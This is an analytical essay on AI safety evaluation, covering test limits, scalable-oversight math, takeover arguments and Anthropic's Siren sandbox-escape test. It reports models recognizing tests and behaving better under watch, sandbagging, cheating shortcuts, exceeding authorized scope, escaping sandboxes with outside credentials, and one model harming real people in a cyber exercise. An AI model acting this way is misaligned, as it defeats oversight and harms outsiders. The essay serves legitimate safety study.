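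Developers can partly protect themselves by scheduling checks by capability growth instead of by date, so that checks come more often as progress speeds up. But developers will not build safeguards correspondingly faster unless AI speeds up that work too. METR found acceleration on well-specified tasks that a program can grade, but much safety work is hard to specify.

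## Can a test show that a model lacks a dangerous ability?

A safety check can miss a dangerous ability even when it is done in time. A model that completes a dangerous task in a fair test has the ability, but one that fails doesn't necessarily lack it. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, or chosen a task unlike the real danger. The model may also have recognized the test or held back on purpose.

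A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability if the test catches most models that have it. Suppose testers think there is a 30% chance that a new model can carry out some attack, and their test catches 60% of the models that can. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops only to about 15%. With a test that catches 95%, it would drop to about 2%. Repeating the weaker test helps little if every run lacks the same necessary tool. Testers rarely know their test's catch rate, because they would need models already known to have the ability to measure it.

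A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models exploit loopholes in tests more often than they used to. But testers can often tell whether a pass was genuine by reading the record of what the model did. After a failure, the record covers only what the model tried, so testers still have to guess what it could have done with a different approach.

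### Better tools and more attempts

People can make a model much more capable without retraining it from scratch. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed techniques such as better prompts, web browsing and programs that organize many calls to a model. They estimated that matching the gain from most of these techniques would take more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and that matching some would take more than a twentyfold increase.

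Those gains are large compared with the safety buffers developers have used. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that had barely avoided triggering an alarm could have a margin of just a factor of 1.5 left by the next test. A fivefold improvement in tools would have exceeded that margin. The gains were measured on ordinary benchmarks and varied by task, so they may not carry over to dangerous abilities, but a developer can't count on that.

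The problem has probably grown since 2023. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power on each answer. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work, is still a key factor in what the best systems can do. A test result therefore describes a model with a particular set of tools and budget, and attackers may have better tools or more money.

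Criminals can also try more often than testers, and for some attacks they need only one success. If a model succeeds at an attack in 2% of attempts, testers who try it ten times have an 82% chance of seeing no success, while a criminal who tries it 200 times has a 98% chance of at least one.

### Stand-ins for a real attack

Researchers can't ethically have people make a biological weapon to test whether a model helps, so they use stand-ins, such as harmless research problems or written plans for fictional attacks.

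In one early trial, the RAND Corporation randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were (p = 0.64). This is weak evidence of safety, because a trial this small could easily miss a real effect. If a model doubled people's success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 20 people in each group would miss the effect more than two-thirds of the time. The RAND trial also used models from summer 2023, which are far behind current ones.

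*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study at Amazon that also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers recruited people with little or no specialist training to plan fictional attacks. One group had only ordinary internet search, another had the model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them. This let the researchers measure separately how much the model helped people write a plan and how much it helped them improve one.

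Graders sometimes rated the instructions in the model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. Expert-level ratings for the instructions were therefore not enough to establish added danger. A single score for all four kinds of weapon could also have hidden the added danger found for radiological weapons.

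Amazon's biology result is less reassuring than it looks. That part of the study excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree, whereas Anthropic's threshold covers people with an undergraduate science degree. People with more training might make better use of the same model. The study also graded only written plans, and someone with a good plan may lack the laboratory skills to carry it out. Grading plans alone could therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, or miss the help it would give someone whose experiment had gone wrong.

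*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a trial of Claude Mythos 5.2 that included expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. In each of two scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new or important.

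Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for new biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but wanted to know what result would have crossed it. This matters because a company that hasn't set a figure beforehand can treat almost any rise as modest. He also doubted that the method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. The teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, so the trial may have understated what the model could do in a better setup.

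### Tests that models have outgrown

A test can help rule out an ability only while models fail it. Once the leading models all score near the maximum, the test is saturated. It no longer distinguishes between them, and it gives no upper limit on what they can do.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can manage is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length grows tenfold in a year, so test tasks ten times longer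 than today's models can manage would stay out of reach for only about a year.

Building such tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. METR's new suite relies mostly on estimates of how long people would take, which saves money but makes the results less certain.

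Time horizons can mislead even when the human task times behind them are accurate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a task that takes people 30 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that plans its checks around a steady doubling time could misjudge how fast the underlying ability is improving.

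METR's update also included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff scored the designs. METR judged none of them good enough to use, but it rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below" it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give reason to doubt that AI can already run a research program alone. But METR had few such tasks, and models improved a lot in a year.

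Tests of checkable tasks can also make models look better than they are at ordinary work. Faisal reports that the author and investor Ramez Naam analyzed internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Naam estimated that models could handle real work tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. METR's chart implied figures 33 and 41 times higher. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, similarly found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability index did not meet its standard for employees.

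This gap may be somewhat reassuring about plans that need months of sound judgment. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually see right away whether an attempt worked, as in a test graded by a program.

### Models that recognize a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK institute AISI, warns that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of the runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

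A model may consider that a situation might be a test without believing that it is, and even a model that believes it may behave no differently. Evaluation awareness matters most when testers want to know what a model chooses to do, because good behavior during a test may be poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. It matters less for tests of ability, unless the model responds by underperforming.

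Some evidence suggests that awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted release of the same underlying model, in a setting that made cheating easy. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after the addition of a sentence saying that the setting was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference, with the rate going from 57% to 53%.

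peralice calls the work very tentative, and it tested one setting over a couple of days. The model may also have read the sentence as a hint to behave well. Even so, a tester who saw only the second condition would have underestimated the cheating in the first almost fivefold.

Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator reviewed transcripts from automated audits using interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into terms people can study. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the results linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

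But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little idea of whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Anyone deciding whether to release the model needs that information most. The audits would still be informative if awareness changed only trivial choices, but if it suppressed most of the bad behavior, they would be weak evidence of how the model acts when it sees no sign of a test.

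Outside evaluators also struggle to interpret results when a model may recognize that it is being tested. GPT-6 Astra mentioned evaluations much more often in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to Astra, concluded that this made its tests "somewhat useless", as the news site Transformer put it. After a security incident during AISI's testing of Claude Mythos 5, AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the tests (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)).

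Bad behavior is still good evidence even when a model suspects it is being tested. During one exercise, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with it. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure, whatever the model wrote about simulations.

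### Holding back on purpose

Sandbagging is harder to detect than awareness of being tested, because a model that deliberately does badly can look like one that is simply weak. A model might also sandbag without any long-term plot, for example by quietly doing poor work on a task it has ethical doubts about instead of refusing openly.

A model that can help with a weapon might still score low on a test of that ability, because it refuses openly or quietly underperforms. Training away the refusals before the test would not necessarily remove the underperformance. If it remained, the testers would see only a low score, with no refusal to explain it.

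Testers could look for underperformance by comparing a model's scores on tasks that sound harmful with its scores on harmless tasks of the same difficulty. Suppose a model solves 20% of problems presented as weapons research and 50% of equally difficult problems presented as medical research. The gap suggests that the model can solve more of the weapons problems than it did, which testers could not have inferred from the 20% score alone.

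The comparison would miss a model that underperformed on both sets. It is also hard to make two tasks equally difficult when one is hard because it requires dangerous knowledge.

### What 300 clean trials can establish

Suppose a developer runs 300 independent trials of a model's behavior and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure per trial is *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

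(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

A clean record is therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. The true number could be zero, but the test does not establish that. For large samples, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so the developer would need about three million clean trials to lower it to one in a million.

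The trials also have to be independent. If the developer ran ten scenarios 30 times each and the model did the same thing on every repeat of a scenario, the developer would effectively have only ten trials, and the upper bound would be 26%.

Above all, real use has to resemble the test. Suppose 1% of users' requests are of a kind the developer never tested, and the model fails on all of them. It would then fail 10,000 times in a million uses, even if it never failed on any other request. More trials of the tested kinds would not reveal these failures.

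In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI describes an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement on the test, but how low a failure rate can be inferred for real use depends on the number of independent trials and on whether Astra recognized what the trials were for.

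### How developers can learn more

The most direct remedy is better elicitation, in which testers can give a model better tools and larger budgets, and train it further on the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained language models to hide an ability, then tried to recover it. Training on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored it fully. This is encouraging, but those models had no strategy for resisting the training. Testers may also have no demonstrations of an attack that nobody has carried out.

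Reading a model's reasoning can help evaluators tell whether it cannot do a task or is failing on purpose. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that strategic underperformance was unlikely (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*). OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved, and it has become less reliable since. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes.

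Interpretability could eventually do better because it does not rely on what a model writes. Researchers could look for signs that a model has information its answers leave out, or compare its behavior with and without an internal signal that it is being tested. But such work still has far to go, as Anthropic's 43% figure illustrates. Anthropic's tools found a link between the model's awareness of being tested and its choices, though the effect on the audit results remained unclear.

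Outside testers reduce the temptation for a company to stop looking once it likes the result, but only as far as their access allows. On October 20, 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

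METR agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If models are safe largely because they cannot yet do great harm, the case for their safety depends on capability tests and weakens each time a stronger model passes them.

METR's review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. For its later study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence the company had removed, which makes reporting on outside tests more honest.

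Real use can expose failures too rare to be likely to show up in testing. If a model fails once in 100,000 uses, a test of 300 trials has about a 0.3% chance of catching the failure, while a million uses should produce about ten failures. Developers can get some of this evidence before release. OpenAI says it monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents search for misbehavior (AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026)).

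Evaluators still have to find the failures among a huge number of harmless records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems during tests. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the scan missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among the missed transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million and had Claude review those. It found no further cases as serious.

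The wide search is better evidence than a few hundred trials. But Anthropic took about seven months to discover an incident in its own records, and a company may not have that long if an ability can cause a catastrophe the first time somebody uses it. Companies also get no such records from people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

Developers can also act before the evidence is conclusive, by strengthening safeguards when they "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is the best response to the weakness of negative results, because it treats uncertainty as a reason for caution. As tests saturate and fewer models can be shown to lack an ability, developers increasingly have to justify releasing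 them by showing that the safeguards work.

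## Do safeguards that worked at one stage hold at the next?

A developer that can't show a model is harmless has to rely on safeguards, most of which it developed on weaker models. The fourth premise of the staged plan is that safety accumulates, so each generation starts with protections that worked on the last. But a safeguard can pass a test because it is strong or because the tested model was weak, and the result looks the same in both cases.

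### What a passed test leaves open

A safeguard that worked at one stage may fail at the next. If a model never gets out of a sandbox, the sandbox may be secure against any model, or this model may have lacked the skill or a reason to try. The developer can't learn which explanation is right until a stronger model is already running in the same sandbox.

A safeguard that stops one model can fail against the next. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into the network in AISI's Zero Energy range, but the Astra models succeeded. A developer relying on Sol's results would have thought the network was secure until the Astra models broke in.

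Developers can get some evidence that a safeguard will hold at the next stage by testing it against attackers stronger than their current model, such as human experts who use the model and know how the safeguard works. A safeguard that stops them will probably also stop a slightly better model. This method no longer works once models are better attackers than the experts.

Rules about who may use a model depend little on how capable it is, so they last longer than classifiers, which have to keep up with what the model can do. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it kept Fable 5's biological safeguards. But it gave the cyber classifiers a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, accepting that they would block some harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger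 bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 55% fewer blocked requests, and that Anthropic considered its safeguards just as robust.

Safety is supposed to accumulate this way, with engineers reusing safeguards that still work, adding caution when a model gains ability, and relaxing it after they improve the safeguard. But these classifiers protect against people who misuse a model, and it is harder to know whether a safeguard will hold when the model itself is working against it.

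### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* contains the best-known argument that safeguards from one stage will fail at a later one. Yudkowsky argues that people can learn from the failures of weak systems, but a capable enough system with the wrong goals could overpower everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. The first system that capable must therefore already be safe. Its developers can only have trained it to be safe under conditions where failure was survivable, so the training has to work under conditions it never included.

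Yudkowsky doesn't consider the problem impossible in principle. He thinks people could solve it with a hundred years and unlimited retries.

He gives several reasons to expect that safety will not carry over from one stage to the next. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems, or may return after a first fix. For example, a system may deliberately look better behaved than it is. He argues that if this problem appears about midway through the sequence of problems, around half of all the problems will appear only after systems have started hiding them. The figure of half follows from the assumed midpoint, so it illustrates the worry but is not an empirical estimate.

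Researchers can try to produce later problems early, in small models. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps, but only if they foresee the right problems, manage to reproduce them, and find solutions that still work on the real problems. A system also has no real choice about whether to seize control until it could succeed. He expects training against an imitation of that choice to produce patches that fail in a far more intelligent system.

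The argument assumes that people could not recover from a failure at the dangerous level, and that training done at safe levels will not carry over to it. Neither assumption is certain. A system might do enormous damage and still be stoppable, in which case people could try again.

Someone who expects continuous progress can reply that no single attempt is critical. The first system with any chance of overpowering people would have a very small chance, so it would probably fail, and people would respond before building a system with better odds.

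The reply depends on whether a system with poor odds would act or wait. Yudkowsky thinks it could wait while its abilities grew, so the small failures meant to serve as warnings would never happen. But a model that expects its developer to retrain or replace it has a reason to act early, because it can't count on a later chance. Models have so far misbehaved early and often visibly, as the reply predicts. They were mostly pursuing tasks people had given them, though, so this is weak evidence about a system that wanted control for itself, and developers would have no record of a system that was waiting successfully.

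Even if the reply is right, developers who work in stages get more opportunities to learn but also have to succeed more often, because each attempt carries some chance of an irreversible failure.

### Whether capability outruns alignment

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities start to work well far outside the situations it was trained on. He argues that the system's alignment will not generalize as well as its abilities, and that the turn will probably break many of the properties that had kept the system aligned.

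Yudkowsky explains this difference by arguing that the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. A model with a false belief makes bad predictions and fails at tasks, so training removes the belief. Sound reasoning also works in almost every subject. But training does not correct a wrong goal that produces the right behavior throughout. For example, a model might learn never to enter a computer system without permission, or it might learn never to do so where a monitor would notice. It behaves the same way in both cases until it can tell when a monitor would miss the intrusion.

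Yudkowsky compares this with human evolution, which selected people only for leaving descendants. Humans eventually became intelligent enough to invent contraception, and did so quickly by evolutionary standards. The example shows that abilities can outgrow the process that produced them. It is weaker evidence about AI because developers, unlike evolution, can examine a system partway through training and change the method.

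*What is the "sharp left turn"?*, an explainer, breaks the scenario into separate claims. One is that abilities will spread to many domains, possibly all at once. Another is that alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the change. A third is that developers will be too slow to intervene. If abilities spread one domain at a time, developers could extend their safety training to each new domain.

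*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capability. One reason is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For example, people who couldn't design a bridge can still see that one has collapsed. Another is that language models learn a great deal about what people value from their training text before they can carry out long plans.

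The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about supervision. People who keep reviewing a model's work can correct it in each new situation, but they can't do this for a system that learns and acts on its own. The review is mostly pessimistic. Its distinction makes the dispute more practical, because the question becomes whether supervision can keep up with the models.

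### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

People can't check everything a fast, highly skilled system does. One proposal keeps the staged plan but has AI do much of the checking. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, and if the stronger model proves safe, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such oversight would succeed. Tegmark, who debated LeCun in Toronto, was one of the four researchers. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, usually the weaker model, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Models played both roles and received a separate Elo rating for each, as chess players do. If the Guard's rating is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard wins with probability

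1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The Guard wins half its games when both players have equal ratings, about 91% when it is rated 400 points higher, and about 9% when it is rated 400 points lower.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They proposed that a model needs a minimum of general ability to play a game at all, and that above this minimum, skill rises in a straight line with general ability until it reaches a ceiling. Results from a simple counting game roughly fitted this pattern.

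"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested oversight in four games and estimated the chance that a model could successfully oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher in general ability. At that gap, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the stronger model's about ten times in eleven.

| Game | The Guard's task | Which side gains more from ability | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
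| Mafia | Five villagers must identify a hidden killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the correct side of an argument | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The estimates already assume that the overseers cover the gap in the best number of steps, so using more or fewer would not improve them.

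More encouragingly, the Guard gained more from added ability than the Houdinis did in three of the four games. In Wargames, the more capable Houdinis escaped hardly more often than the weaker ones, so the Guard's low success rate comes from its poor starting position, which a developer might improve by designing better oversight. In Backdoor Code, the more capable Houdinis did better because they more often produced a flaw that worked, not because they hid flaws better.

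These rates are poor forecasts for current systems. The models are much less capable than those of late 2026, and the researchers told them to misbehave instead of training them to. Acting out an escape in a story is also very different from escaping. Neighboring generations may be less than 400 points apart, which would make each check easier. The paper is more useful for showing what happens when one check depends on another.

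### How errors compound

Every step in the chain has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiply the success rates. In the simplest version of their model, ratings in the oversight game rise one point for every point of general ability. Let *D* be the total gap in general ability the chain has to cover, *n* the number of equal steps, and *A* the Guard's advantage over an equally capable Houdini. The Houdini's rating then exceeds the Guard's by *D*/*n* − *A* at each step.

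Take a gap of 1,000 points and a Guard advantage of 600.

| Steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 88% | 61% |
| 6 | 92% | 62% |
| 10 | 95% | 58% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Adding smaller steps helps a great deal at first. A weak overseer would almost certainly fail against the final model directly, but it can reach that model through several intermediate ones. However, even a tiny step has a 3% chance of failure here, because the Guard sometimes loses to a model no stronger than itself. Beyond six steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of making each step smaller.

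The result also depends on the Guard starting with an advantage. Without one, a single step across the same gap succeeds about 0.3% of the time, and dividing the gap into smaller steps lowers the chance further. Small steps can therefore help good oversight work across a larger capability gap, but they can't make up for oversight that fails against an equally capable model.

To have a 95% chance of getting through ten steps, a developer would need each one to succeed about 99.5% of the time. That would require the Guard to be about 915 points ahead in the oversight game at every step. Engels and colleagues cite a much stricter standard for American nuclear reactors, which allows less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

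They also calculate how long people could expect to keep control if every round of oversight carried the same risk of permanently losing it. With a 5% risk per round, the chance of still having control falls below half after about 13.5 rounds, or four and a half years at three rounds a year. With a 1% risk, it takes 23 years. In practice the risk would change, since developers might learn from near misses or the models might become harder to oversee. But the calculation gives developers a reason to build new generations less often, as well as to improve each check.

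Multiplying the rates assumes the steps are independent, which they might not be. If a model with bad aims gets past one check, it becomes the overseer at the next, where it could approve a successor that shares those aims. The first mistake would then make a later one more likely. Developers can reduce this danger by keeping people and several older models involved, so that no single model decides whether the next one is safe. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could reduce errors or make them worse.

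Newer methods are meant to limit errors while a model is in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines cautious rules for AI agents with conformal methods, which use past cases to set a limit on how often a system will be wrong. It offers formal guarantees for tasks with a sequence of actions. But conformal guarantees usually require new cases to resemble past ones, and the cases a much stronger model produces may not.

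### The Claude models in a weakened sandbox

In recent Claude models, a safety problem grew worse and then much better. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its behavior in alignment tests roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. AISI then gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and without its cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The release check had not led Anthropic to expect this. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the cyber incidents.

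Anthropic also built a test called Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) describe in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*. It gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something useful outside it. In *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, 杨 (2026) says the test covers more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 flawed sandboxes. A second, stronger sandbox surrounds each one to protect real systems. The instructions may stress urgency but never authorize the model to leave.

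Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Pogorelec. Siren's full results also include a stricter rate that counts only use without reasonable authorization. 杨 reports that this rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2.

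This looks like a successful correction. A problem became visible while people could still recover from it, and within months it was far less common in new models. Capability had not fallen, as Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of known software flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. This counts against any claim that better abilities must come with worse behavior. Anthropic's researchers suspect the improvement came from training that taught the models to respect boundaries, but they don't fully know the cause, so they can't be sure of repeating it.

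The correction was also incomplete. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They mostly left alone what they found there, which is much better than misusing it, but a sandbox is supposed to protect people even when a model chooses badly. O'Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models are better at finding ways out and can do more serious things afterwards. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is about 13-fold, so the total risk would still rise if each incident became more than 13 times as harmful.

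Anthropic reduced the problem further by adding safeguards around the models. Clear instructions about the sandbox and its limits cut attempts to reach outside by 68% to 96%. When Anthropic combined these instructions with a tool for reporting flaws and a program that checks actions before they run, unauthorized use fell to 0.1% for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models tested. Safeguards like these are a good reason to expect some safety to carry over, because a developer can put them around its next model too. But the zero rates are less conclusive than the 1,700 scenarios suggest, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.2% if every scenario counts as an independent trial, but about 11% if only the 26 sandboxes do.

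The models' growing suspicion that they are being tested further weakens the case that the correction worked. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but their disagreement about test awareness leaves the cause of the later improvement open. If Mythos 5.2 still had Mythos 5's tendencies but behaved perfectly whenever it suspected a test, it would have to suspect one in about 92% of scenarios to bring the rate down from 39% to 3.1%.

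That explanation assumes a lot, and some real improvement seems more likely. If awareness suppressed the behavior in only 43% of scenarios, the share cheema reports from Anthropic's audits, the rate would still be about 22%. But the model raised the possibility of a test in 96% of AISI's runs, so 92% is possible. These figures can't settle the question because they come from different tests. Anthropic would have to show that the improvement remains when the model has no reason to suspect a test.

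## What have developers done when a model reached a threshold?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to act on warnings from their own tests. Three times between May 2025 and September 2026, one of them added safeguards to a model it thought could be dangerous without them, then released it. In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into other companies' systems during a test.

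### Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

Anthropic began preparing its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections before it had a model that needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons, and the company expected later models to come near the threshold. It decided to put the new protections on its next top model even if tests did not show they were necessary. This gave engineers a chance to find faults in the protections before anyone's safety depended on them.

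The main experiment on the new model, Claude Opus 4, measured how much it helped people draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to work. One group had only basic internet resources, and others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, a 2.53-fold improvement by Anthropic's calculation. In other tests, the model carried out long virology tasks or answered questions about weapons.

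| Test | Danger ruled out | Serious concern | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, improvement over the internet alone | 2.8-fold or less | 5-fold or more | 2.53-fold | 1.70-fold |
| First virology task, five attempts | Below 50% | Above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Second virology task, five attempts | Below 50% | Above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | None set | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

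On the planning trial alone, Anthropic could have declared Opus 4 acceptable. But the groups were small, and each average had a margin of 13 percentage points. At the extremes of those margins, the improvement could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 6.3-fold. Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out danger. The model had also passed the level of serious concern on one virology task, and Deloitte's experts saw substantially more risk in parts of the process. However, every participant in the planning trial made critical errors, and Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions.

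Even with numerical thresholds, Anthropic had discretion over which protections to apply. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside the more capable Claude Opus 4, scored in the middle range on both virology tasks, where the company's rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic kept it under the older ASL-2 protections because Deloitte's experts had found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. That judgment was reasonable, but a more cautious company could have interpreted the same scores differently.

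One internal team wrote the report on the models' abilities, a second team criticized it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. The report used the best score any version of a model reached during training, so an unlucky final test was less likely to hide an ability.

The classifiers in Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards initially covered only biological weapons, and vetted scientists could get exemptions. Making a biological weapon takes a long series of steps, so an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. It paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks and planned to strengthen the classifiers within days or weeks of learning about a new one. Before the launch, outside testers had found a small number of jailbreaks that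 might have worked, and Anthropic says it identified effective fixes.

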